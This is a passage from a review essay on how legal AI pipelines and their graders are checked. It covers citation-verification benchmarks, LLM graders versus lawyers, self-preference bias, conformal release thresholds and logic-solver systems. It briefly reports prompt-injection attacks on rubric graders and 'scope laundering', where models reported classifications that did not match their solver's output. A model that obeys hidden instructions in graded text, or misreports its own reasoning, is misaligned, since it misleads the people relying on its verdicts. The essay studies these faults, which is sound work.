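The rate of substantive legal errors stayed between 61% and 78% for every combination of model and framework, while the rate of procedural errors, meaning faults in how the agents worked, ranged from 7% to 85%. Better models and frameworks thus removed many procedural errors but far fewer legal ones. A developer who tunes a pipeline to get more final answers right could leave most of the legal errors in place.

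The 68% may be too high, because a grader that looks for many kinds of error has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged each of 19 kinds with a probability of 5%, independently, the share of flawless runs with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

The grader agreed with legal experts 86.9% of the time, but that figure does not separate false alarms from missed errors. Flags also tend to cluster. For instance, errors about deadlines and errors about appeals appeared together 2.8 times as often as chance would predict. If false alarms cluster too, they would inflate the rate less than this calculation implies. The grader also read the whole run, so it may have counted mistakes that the agent later corrected.

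The choice of questions matters even more. Zhou and colleagues gave each closed question four times to each of six models, some of them small or older, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. On questions this hard, a correct answer is more likely to be a lucky choice among the options, and a lucky choice often comes with bad reasons. These percentages are therefore not the error rates a lawyer would meet in everyday work, where the six models would have got many questions right.

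## Comparisons of verifiers with lawyers

An overall agreement rate, such as the 86.9% for Zhou and colleagues' grader, does not show how often a verifier accepts bad work or how often it rejects good work. If a lawyer finds 10 bad citations among 100, a verifier that accepts all 100 agrees with the lawyer on 90% of them but misses all 10 bad ones.

| | Lawyer: bad | Lawyer: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
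| Verifier flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Verifier passes | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The verifier's precision, the share of its flags that are justified, is 8 ÷ 17 ≈ 47%. Its recall, the share of bad citations that it flags, is 8 ÷ 10 = 80%, so its false-accept rate is 20%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound citations that it flags, is 9 ÷ 90 = 10%.

The lawyer and the verifier agree on 89 citations. But a verifier that passed everything would agree with the lawyer on 90 and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

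κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The verifier flags 17% of the citations and the lawyer rejects 10%, so by chance they would agree on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of them. They actually agree on 89%, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) ÷ (1 − 0.764) ≈ 0.53. The verifier that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

A lower agreement rate can correspond to a higher kappa when less agreement is expected by chance. The LLM grader in *LexRubric* agreed with three legal experts on 79.36% of rubric items, and its kappa was 0.589 because chance would have produced about 50% agreement.

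### Errors planted in appellate briefs

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI systems find bad case citations. The three Princeton researchers collected 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, early enough that AI is unlikely to have written any of them. They cut the briefs into excerpts, sampled 1,000 and planted errors in half. They also added 300 statements of what a case had decided, which language models had written for Dahl and colleagues' audit; 258 of these were wrong. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad in one of five ways:

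- the cited case does not exist;
- the case name and the reference belong to different cases;
- the page number is wrong;
- the quotation is slightly off, with one or two words replaced by synonyms;
- the case is real but does not support the claim.

The reference in this test is mostly a list of known alterations, not a lawyer's opinion.

Five models checked 390 of the excerpts, once without tools and once as an agent that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The agent tracked which names, quotations and claims it had confirmed, and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with similar tools. All figures in the table are percentages except in the last column, where they are calculated from the published figures.

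| System | Recall without search | Recall with search | Precision with search | False flags per 100 sound citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 47.6 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5 | 65.3 | 20.2 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.7 | 59.8 | 27.8 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.9 | 57.7 | 24.5 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 15.1 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8 | 76.1 | 6 |

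Search raised GPT-5's recall by nearly 20 points, to 82.8%, with a precision of 47.6%. At those rates, it would catch about 917 of the 1,107 bad citations in the full set, but about 1,009 of its 1,926 flags would be false. The full set has 3,392 sound citations. These estimates are approximate because they assume the 390 test excerpts had the same mix as the full set, and because a system can flag one citation more than once.

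A quarter of the citations in this set are bad, far more than a court would normally see. Suppose a court receives 1,000 citations and 20 are bad. GPT-5 would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 290 sound ones, so about 5% of its flags would be correct. Claude Code would catch 13 and wrongly flag about 63, so 17% of its flags would be correct. About 99.5% of the citations that GPT-5 passed would be sound, compared with 98% of all the citations the court received.

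Filings drafted by a chatbot contain more errors, but most of GPT-5's flags would still be false. The researchers had eight successive free versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from 92 prompts. The share of citations with a non-existent case or a mismatched name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At that last rate, only about one flag in five would be genuine, even if GPT-5 caught every such error.

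In the breakdown by category, GPT-5 with search caught every non-existent case and every mismatched name. The first result overstates its ability, because the planted references cited series of law reports that do not exist. Chatbots usually invent a case in a real series, which is harder to spot. GPT-5 caught about 83% of the claims that the cited case did not support, while Claude Code caught 66%.

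Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch. The paper gives two figures for GPT-5, 18.2% and 52.8%, and Claude Code caught only 3.6%. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* attributes this to missing information, since free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Newer models still struggle with them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 configurations of frontier models, which caught 93–100% of easy errors but only 37–61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Telling the models to look for support at the cited page helped them catch more errors but also produced more false alarms.

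Missing information also causes false alarms. The test excerpts contained about 130 correct citations that could not be found on CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these and the worst system flagged two-thirds, apparently because weaker models treated a failed search as proof that the citation was invented. Claude Code flagged 11%. It often searched for the opinion's content instead of its reference number, which finds the case but doesn't check the number.

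Real briefs would probably be harder. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 36.7% of the excerpts, which had a median of two citations each. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations.

Some of the flags first counted as false alarms were correct. GPT-5 found over ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", and the researchers corrected their answer key. This is a practical argument for using such a tool even on carefully written briefs, provided someone has time to review the flags.

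### One set of rulings, two sets of marks

Deciding whether a whole piece of legal reasoning is sound is harder than checking a citation against its source. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested this with the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, took the 2025 exam under the candidates' time limits. Unlike the human candidates, all three models could search a collection of statutes, commentary and past rulings.

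On the 50-question knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude got 20 questions right, but it answered only 30 before time ran out because of limits on how often the software could call it. GPT-4.1 had scored 88.4% on questions from earlier years. These scores are respectable, but the examining committee had expected more than 90% from anyone with access to the law.

The models then had to write a ruling on a set of facts. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and a single cardinal error meant failure. The committee and GPT-4o both marked the rulings. GPT-4o had marking criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

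| Ruling by | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three rulings. Claude cited provisions that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 addressed a problem that did not arise from the facts. GPT-4o would have passed all three with high marks, and it gave almost the same marks to a ruling that the committee considered hopeless as to one that came closer to passing. The two sets of marks were closest on language, where GPT-4o gave each ruling 8 out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. The committee members admitted that the rulings had at first seemed valid to them too, until they read them more closely.

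Three rulings on one case are a small sample, and all the models are old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the three candidates from 2025. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a strong model would grade now, but it does show that a grader given the right answer can still miss a text's departures from it.

### Which lawyer counts as right

Newer studies report better results for model graders, but the results depend on which human verdict the models are compared with. Sebastian Nagl's *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of how people and models grade legal answers (not the fact-checking survey of the same name), cites a 1968 experiment in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. An average or a majority vote is therefore a much more reliable reference than one lawyer's verdict.

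Vals AI's graders matched the majority view of three attorneys better than the attorneys matched one another (kappas of 0.71 to 0.73, against 0.64). Nagl points out that these are different comparisons, which affects claims that a grader does as well as a lawyer. If three lawyers were each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, independently, a fourth lawyer of the same quality would agree with any one of them 68% of the time, but with their majority 74% of the time. The graders' higher agreement may be partly due to comparing them with a majority.

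When three Thai examiners disagreed over bar exam essays on a point the marking rules did not cover, 22 of 26 LLM graders agreed or nearly agreed with the majority. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. A verifier with this tendency would tend to flag unusual but arguable claims, and an asylum seeker may have no other kind left.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) found that machine errors often coincide with human disagreement. Its system looked for statutes that French courts had applied without citing them, and produced 66 false alarms. Human annotators had disagreed on 45 of these. In 37 of the 66, the statute's language appeared in the text, for example in a party's argument, but the court had not applied the statute. Counting all 66 as errors slightly overstates the system's failures, though a lawyer would still have to review them.

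### Style, hidden instructions and self-preference

GPT-4o's marks in the Polish study suggest that polished prose can keep a grader from noticing legal errors. LLM and human graders both tend to favour long answers, and according to Nagl, human graders also reward neat handwriting and legal jargon. These biases are a reason to distrust both kinds of grader.

Unlike human examiners, language models may obey instructions hidden in the text they are grading. Nagl cites tests in which 56.9% of such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded. The danger is greatest when the verifier reads something an opponent wrote, such as a brief.

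A grader may also favour its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks where a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the answer themselves. Using several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it. On medical conversations, where the criteria leave room for opinion, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

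Hiding which model wrote an answer does not do much to reduce a model's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it. Unexpectedly, revealing which model had written each answer made the bias slightly smaller. The models also favoured answers from others in their own model family about as much as their own answers.

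Neither study used legal texts, so the size of the effect in law is unknown. Part of the effect may come from correlated errors rather than favouritism, because a model may misread a criterion the same way when it writes and when it grades.

### The same weakness inside the system and in its score

These faults affect both pipelines and their evaluation, because LLM graders serve as verifiers inside pipelines and also produce many of the published scores used to judge pipelines, including most of the benchmark results above. If the verifier and the grader miss the same errors, a study will overstate how well the verifier works.

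Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, and neither the verifier nor the study's grader can detect 40 of them. The verifier removes the other 60. The grader counts 60 errors before the check and none after it, so the study reports that verification eliminated every error, even though 40 remain.

A grader that is equally lenient to everyone distorts scores more than rankings. Nagl notes that a grader's scores can correlate perfectly with those of human examiners and still be three points too high on every paper. That would not change a ranking, but it would let weak candidates pass an exam. Self-preference distorts rankings too, because it helps some systems and not others. A study of a legal pipeline should therefore use a grader from a different model family than the drafter and the verifier, and have lawyers check a sample that includes work the grader passed.

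### Narrow questions with the source at hand

The evidence mostly supports defenders of LLM graders, who argue that graders do worst when asked for an overall mark and agree much better with experts when given a narrow question and the text needed to answer it.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of asking a narrow question. Its graders assessed legal reasoning either issue by issue or on a single overall scale. They agreed more when grading issue by issue, even though the prompt for the overall scale also contained the court's judgment and the rubric. Strong models came reasonably close to the lawyers but were less strict, and sometimes accepted a similar but incorrect legal concept. Such a grader might, for example, accept "void" where the correct answer is "voidable".

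Rubrics that experts write for a particular task have a similar effect. Nagl, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 student answers from four US law school exams. Its marks correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. On German criminal law papers, adding a sample solution and a marking scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with the human markers from 0.31 to 0.60, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

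In the Polish study, Karp and colleagues had the models answer narrow procedural questions about 101 past cases before the exam, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal and when the contract notice appeared. GPT-4.1 got 98.6% of the yes-or-no questions right. Some were easy to get right by default, since only 4% of the appeals were late, but the contrast with the marking of whole rulings is still large. GANDR's Critic, which compares one claim with one passage, also agreed fairly well with its annotators, though the sample favoured it.

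Breaking a judgement into small questions can also make it less accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, which Nagl reviews, attorneys assessed answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their rankings from pairwise comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, but their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. When GPT-5.4 judged the answers, the correlations were 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with the rubric. The rubrics may have been poor, and the three levels were artificial. Still, lawyers can apparently recognise a better answer even when they cannot identify which rubric item makes it better.

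A more basic limit is that most of these graders worked from an expert's solution or a rubric, which a benchmark can supply. A pipeline deciding a new case has the statute and the file but no reference answer. Nagl reports that without a reference answer, LLM graders agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. The good results with rubrics are therefore better evidence for trusting published scores than for trusting a verifier on new cases.

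*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model as a grader, in a role similar to a verifier's. The researchers, from the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, gave the model a contract, a question and an answer, but no reference answer. The model split the answer into separate statements, marked each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and listed important points the answer had left out. The researchers based this method on interviews with four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work.

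Its scores for correctness correlated with those of legal experts at 0.26 on the company's own contracts and at 0.70 on a set drawn from LegalBench. Generic LLM graders scored below 0.1 on both. On the company's contracts, it also matched the experts' mark 95% of the time, but since over 90% of answers were typically fully correct, a grader that gave every answer full marks would have matched them almost as often. The LegalBench set included 20 answers that the researchers had made wrong on purpose, which may be easier to detect than natural mistakes. The answers and the grades came from two versions of the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers chose different versions to avoid self-preference, but the medical study suggests that belonging to the same model family is enough to cause it.

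The method also helped the lawyers. When two experts marked 150 answers statement by statement instead of on a five-point scale, their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, but their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. Lawyers can usually use the contract to check whether a statement is correct, but not whether it matters to the client.

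## Checks done by databases, programs and statistical thresholds

A language model that checks another model's legal reasoning may make the same mistakes. Some pipelines instead decide by text comparison, numerical threshold or logical derivation, which always give the same result for the same input. GANDR's format check and LawThinker's statute lookup are simple examples. More ambitious systems use such checks to decide which claims a user sees, or to derive a criminal sentence or a tax bill. The weak point of these systems is the input, because a language model usually has to turn the facts, and sometimes the law, into a form that a program can process.

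### Exact quotations in labour law

Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, describe a pipeline that answers questions in Bangla about the Bangladesh Labour Act, where a mistake about notice or wages can cost a worker income. Most of its eleven agents run on GPT-4o mini. It works in six steps:

1. Before any question arrives, a program divides the Act into linked provisions. Each exception is a separate unit with a link to the rule it qualifies, and other links follow cross-references.
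2. Agents identify the legal issue, search the Act and follow the links, so that a search that finds a rule also brings in its exceptions.
3. One advocate argues for the worker and another for the employer. Neither has a search tool, and they may cite only the provisions already retrieved. A third agent states the governing rule without picking a winner.
4. A program gives each claim a trust score. If evidence is missing, the system can search again.
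5. An agent drafts an opinion, and claims that score below a threshold drop out.
6. A program confirms that each cited provision is among those retrieved and contains the quoted words exactly, apart from spacing. It removes any claim that fails.

Taking the search tool away from the advocates reduced unsupported claims from 6.4% to 1.2%. Adding the scoring and quotation checks reduced citation errors from 44.1% to 0.9%. The second result is partly circular, because a citation counts as correct if it passes the pipeline's own checks, and the pipeline deletes claims that fail them.

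The system rejected about 12% of claims, but it releases an opinion if at least one claim passes the checks, which happened for 99% of the 500 test questions. This is risky in law because a rejected claim may be the exception that decides the case. The links cover only cross-references within a chapter, so the system can also miss an exception in another chapter.

The trust score is a weighted sum:

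trust = 0.35 × (share of cited provisions that exist) + 0.25 × (share of quotations that match) + 0.20 × (retrieval score) + 0.20 × (advocate's own confidence)

None of the four terms measures whether the quoted words support the claim. Suppose an advocate in the grocery case claims that the guardian may cancel the purchase, and correctly quotes "may be revoked" from Article 9. With the maximum on the first three terms and a confidence of 0.9, the claim scores 0.98. A correct claim with an equally accurate quotation and the same confidence would score no higher. A language model looks for missing exceptions and contradictions, but its findings can only trigger another search, not change the score.

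### What the release threshold guarantees

Faria and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping an average error rate below a chosen limit. A legal reviewer labels n claims from earlier runs as faithful or unfaithful to the statute. The program then finds the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n+1) · R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

R is the observed false-accept rate at that threshold, and α is the limit. The method's proof requires R to be the number of unfaithful claims accepted divided by n, the total number of labelled claims.

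With 199 labelled claims and k false accepts, R is k/199 and the left side simplifies to (k + 1)/200. If α is 0.10, k can be at most 19. A threshold of 0.70 that let through 31 unfaithful claims would give 0.16 and fail, while one of 0.80 that let through 19 would give exactly 0.10 and pass. The 1/(n+1) term counts the next, unlabelled claim as a false accept. With fewer than nine labelled claims, no threshold can meet the rule at this α, and the system rejects everything.

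The measured false-accept rate was 0.081, within the limit of 0.10, compared with 0.147 when a language model decided which claims to accept. Faria and colleagues do not report how many claims the reviewer labelled, or whether they measured the 0.081 rate on the same claims they used to set the threshold. If they did, the rate was certain to be below 0.10.

The guarantee assumes that future claims resemble the labelled ones, so that any order of arrival was equally likely. An amendment to the Act, a new backbone model or a harder mix of questions can break this assumption. It can also fail because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average across claims, so the rate could be much higher for questions that combine several provisions if it is lower for simple ones.

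A gate can also meet the 10% limit while missing most of the unfaithful claims. If 25 of the 199 labelled claims were unfaithful, a threshold that accepted 19 of those 25 would satisfy the rule but miss 76% of the errors. The 0.081 is therefore not comparable with the 12% false-accept rate of GANDR's Critic, whose denominator was the under-supported claims. The risk is also higher for a whole opinion than for a single claim. If 8.1% of released claims were unfaithful, independently of one another, an opinion with five claims would contain at least one unfaithful claim about 34% of the time (1 − 0.919⁵).

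The guarantee covers whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is legally correct, because the reviewer labelled each claim for faithfulness to the statute. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a well-cited claim can still be wrong. Two evaluators gave a sample of opinions an average of 4.61 out of 5 for correctness, but the paper does not report the sample size, how well the evaluators agreed, or how many answers matched the reference answers.

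### A drug sentence derived by a solver

Comparing quotations doesn't show whether a rule applies to the facts. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, can determine this if the rule and the facts are both in logical form. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, use a solver in L4L, a system for Chinese criminal law.

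Language models first translate each article into a set of conditions and a penalty range. The developers test the translations on past cases and repair them when the results differ too much from the courts' decisions. The tests catch mistranslations, but the repairs could make a rule match how courts sentence rather than what the statute provides.

In the paper's example, Gong Qiang received 1,000 yuan from a buyer over WeChat, handed over 10 grams of MDMA with an accomplice, and later surrendered to the police. A prosecutor agent and a defence agent extract the facts separately. The prosecutor agent describes Gong as the organiser, while the defence agent describes him as an intermediary and notes that the drug's purity is unknown. Another model converts their accounts into logical statements.

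The solver then goes through the clauses of Article 347, on drug trafficking, from the most severe to the least. A judicial interpretation sets the threshold for a "relatively large" quantity of MDMA at 20 grams, so the two heavier clauses do not apply. The clause for small quantities does, with a maximum of three years, and so does the article on voluntary surrender. Finally, a judge agent chooses a sentence within the range, using similar cases as a guide. It recommends about one year, close to the real outcome, whereas a model working from a prompt alone tended to recommend two years.

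Both agents recorded the weight as 6 grams, although the case summary lists 10. This did not change the penalty range because both weights are below 20 grams. But if the file had listed 22 grams and both agents had recorded 18, the solver would have returned the wrong penalty range despite applying the rules correctly. Giving the agents opposing roles did not expose the discrepancy because both supplied the same number.

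Chen and colleagues published results for the system under its earlier name, L4M. In predicting which articles defining offences applied, L4M had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o alone. The average sentencing error fell from 24.7 to 17.3 months, but Claude Sonnet 4 did better without a solver, at 16.0 months. The researchers also altered facts so that different articles applied. L4M named 56.3% of the affected articles and GPT-4o named 50.7%, but the best single model, DeepSeek V3, nearly matched L4M at 55.9%.

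### A stronger model with the same solver

The same team tested a successor, LexGuard, running on GPT-5.2, against GPT-5.2 alone. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to a case that should alter the outcome, such as intent becoming negligence, from changes that should not, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or a misleading reference to another statute. The table gives percentages except for sentencing error, which uses a measure that gives large errors more weight than an average does.

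| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles defining offences, precision | 70.7 | 81.0 |
| Articles defining offences, recall | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| Articles defining offences, F1 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| Sentencing error, months | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| Prediction changed when it should | 74.3 | 83.5 |
| Prediction stayed the same under misleading additions | 5.7 | 26.0 |

The solver mainly removes articles that do not apply, as expected from a check of each article's conditions, but it also discards some that do, which lowers recall. LexGuard was particularly good at separating similar offences. In cases involving a group of easily confused articles, it picked exactly the right ones 88.7% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2 alone.

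The last row shows that a solver gives little protection against a misleading case file. LexGuard's predictions were more stable than the single model's, but they still changed in about three-quarters of the tests where they should have stayed the same. The agents read the misleading text before the solver receives anything, so they can pass the resulting errors to the solver as facts or candidate articles.

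The solver also barely affected whether the final judgment was legally valid, meaning that the sentence was consistent with the predicted law. LexGuard's judgments were valid in 94.6% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 94.2%. The rate should reach 100% if the solver determined the final judgment, but in LexGuard a language model still produces it.

In an ablation, removing LexGuard's solver lowered F1 from 79.0 to 61.0, below the plain model's 69.9. The remaining agents were designed around the solver and evidently work badly without it, so the 18-point drop overstates what a solver would add to an ordinary model. In the main results, the same plain model scored 75.5 on the same collection of cases, so LexGuard's overall gain is either 3.5 or about nine points. LexGuard also made about ten model calls per case, at a cost of eight cents, and the plain model was not given a matching budget.

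### Rules written by people

Developers can avoid one source of error by having legal experts translate the law into logic. Shen, Liu and colleagues did this in *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs* for the Chinese offence of causing a serious traffic accident. The experts reduced the law to 19 facts, such as the number of deaths and whether the driver fled, and wrote rules that use these facts to select one of three sentencing ranges. The language model only has to find the facts in the case file.

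On 3,000 cases, GPT-4o chose the right range 65.2% of the time from memory, 81.4% when it received the relevant law, and 92.2% when it only extracted facts for the experts' logic. These gains are less impressive because the lightest range is correct in 82.3% of the cases, so always choosing it would beat GPT-4o even when the model received the law. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from the experts' logic, scoring 92.1% with the legal text and 92.2% with the logic. Several other models also reached about 92% with the logic, which suggests that many of the remaining errors come from the rules, the labels or the courts' departures from the pattern rather than from the choice of model.

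Tax law is a cleaner test because most of its rules are calculations. *OpenExempt* (2026) notes that programmers have already encoded real tax laws in Catala, a purpose-built language. SARA, the usual test collection for language models, is much smaller. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) says it contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity and outside references, along with hand-written translations into the logic language Prolog.

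In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) had models either answer SARA's questions directly or translate only the facts and the question into Prolog. In the second method, a program applied the human-written rules. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for calculating the exact tax owed and for deciding whether a statement about a case is true.

| Model | Tax owed, model alone | Tax owed, with Prolog | True or false, model alone | True or false, with Prolog |
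|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.0 |

Using Prolog raised accuracy on calculations and lowered it on true-or-false questions. The losses came from questions without numbers, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. GPT-5.1 answered 92% of these correctly without Prolog and 80% with it. Since the human-written rules also produced the answer key, any error in the Prolog version must come from translating the case or the question. Even on calculations, the best models in the table mistranslated about one case in eight.

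The models may also have seen SARA in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked them to pick the original wording of a question from among close paraphrases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so far more often than chance. When the researchers changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the tax owed fell from 82% to 66% working alone and from 83% to 77% with Prolog. This is a strong argument for a benefits office to use a program, because thresholds and rates change every year and a program applies the new figure without any influence from the old one.

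A solver can also fail visibly, by giving no answer instead of a fluent wrong one. Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which GPT-5 alone got 76% of tax calculations right and 24% wrong. With human-written Prolog rules and a check on the generated code, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 48%. An office could send that 48% to its staff. Whether this is better than using GPT-5 alone depends on how much staff time costs compared with a wrong tax bill.

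Systems in which models also write the rules are harder to evaluate. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) presents a multi-agent system that writes its own formal version of the tax rules. With o4-mini, it was correct on 87.5% of the calculations, but any answer within 10% of the true amount counted as correct. A bill of $10,900 for a taxpayer who owes $10,000 would therefore pass, although the taxpayer would not accept an error that large.

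The best result comes from tax calculation, a task with an unusually complete set of known answers. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) had models turn tax forms and their instructions into programs. The strongest model alone was 66% accurate. Their system compared each cell of the form with returns from OpenTaxSolver, tax software written by humans, and repaired the part of the program responsible for any mismatch. It then calculated all 51 held-out returns correctly. Errors are easy to locate in a tax form because it specifies the order of the calculation and has a box for every intermediate result. An asylum decision has no such boxes or known correct values.

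### What a contract leaves unsaid

Most legal texts are less tidy than an edited tax code. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested solvers on real confidentiality agreements. A system had to decide whether a clause implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In formal logic, a clause implies a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the clause is true.

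One clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement tested against it is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Many lawyers would accept that the clause implies this, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause does not establish. When the researchers relabelled the collection by strict logic, they changed 89 of the original annotators' labels from "implied" or "contradicted" to "neither". Their own two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of the disagreements were about which unstated assumptions to allow.

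Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 63.1% accurate when it answered directly and 74.5% when it translated the text for a solver. Using the solver lowered accuracy for the other four models, although the labels followed the solver's own definition of implication. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, below the 48% that always answering "neither" would have scored. Some translations omitted assumptions, and others were faulty programs.

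Wang and colleagues also told each model to translate the text into logic and classify it by running the solver. Claude scored 83.0% this way, better than the solver alone. But all five models sometimes skipped the formal reasoning and reported a classification that did not match the solver's result. The researchers call this "scope laundering". It is a form of unfaithful explanation, and a pipeline can prevent it by running the solver outside the model and recording the output.

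### Which rules a program can settle

Before a pipeline sends a rule to a program, someone has to decide whether a program can settle it. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A few lines of code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgement. A system that sends both questions to a program may certify compliance when nobody has assessed materiality, while one that sends both to a language model wastes a model call on the deadline.

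Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can distinguish conditions that a fixed procedure can settle from those that need judgement. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B classified 832 conditions. On clear cases their classifications agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99 between pairs of models. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, the kappas were only 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 as checkable by a program, and Llama classified 145 that way.

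No model was consistently the most cautious. GPT-4o was the most reluctant of the four models to call regulatory conditions checkable, but on the rules for an AI agent that handles credit, it wrongly called 71% of the conditions that require judgement checkable, the highest share of any model. Those rules often look mechanical. For example, one forbids the agent to set a field named "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only confirm what the agent recorded.

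More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. On 71 regulatory conditions where the instructions turned disagreement into consensus, the consensus was right 57.7% of the time. Labelling all 71 as checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

Rhodes's remedy, COVER, uses the models' agreement only to choose which conditions to try to check. A model writes a check for each one, and the system tests it on sample records. The check can't simply pass the whole question back to a model. It must read only data that the agent cannot alter, and its result must change when relevant data change but not when a record is reworded. If a check fails any of these requirements, a model or person judges the condition instead.

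On 73 rules for the credit agent, COVER's tests raised precision only from 82.9% under unanimous agreement to 85.0%, and halved the number of automated checks. Unanimous agreement admitted 41 conditions, seven of them wrongly, while the tests admitted 20, three of them wrongly. The tests used 36 artificial records that Rhodes constructed. They cannot establish that a check covers the whole condition, and one check covered only one of a rule's three requirements.

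Rhodes works for a company, Confidential Core AI, and is the sole author of both the remedy and its evaluation, but the paper reports the remedy's failures in detail, including that it missed its target. A more serious weakness is that a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. The kappas do not depend on those labels, but every accuracy figure for that text does. The four models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Rhodes added a small reasoning model, which called even more regulatory conditions checkable than Llama did, but that is little evidence about a frontier system.

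A person labelled 53 whole FINRA rules for a second test, and the models again agreed only weakly, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.48. The two sets of labels give a rough estimate of how much programs can check. The model labelled 153 of the 231 separate conditions (66%) as checkable by a fixed procedure, while the person labelled only 20 of the 53 whole rules (38%) that way. Both could be right, because a program can settle a rule only if it can settle every condition in it. If 66% of conditions were checkable, independently of one another, a program could settle about 44% of rules with two conditions and 29% of rules with three.

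## Evidence from courts, arbitration and public agencies

Many legal pipelines end with a person who reads the output and signs it. Courts have recorded more than two thousand instances of a lawyer, a litigant or occasionally a judge relying on an AI error.

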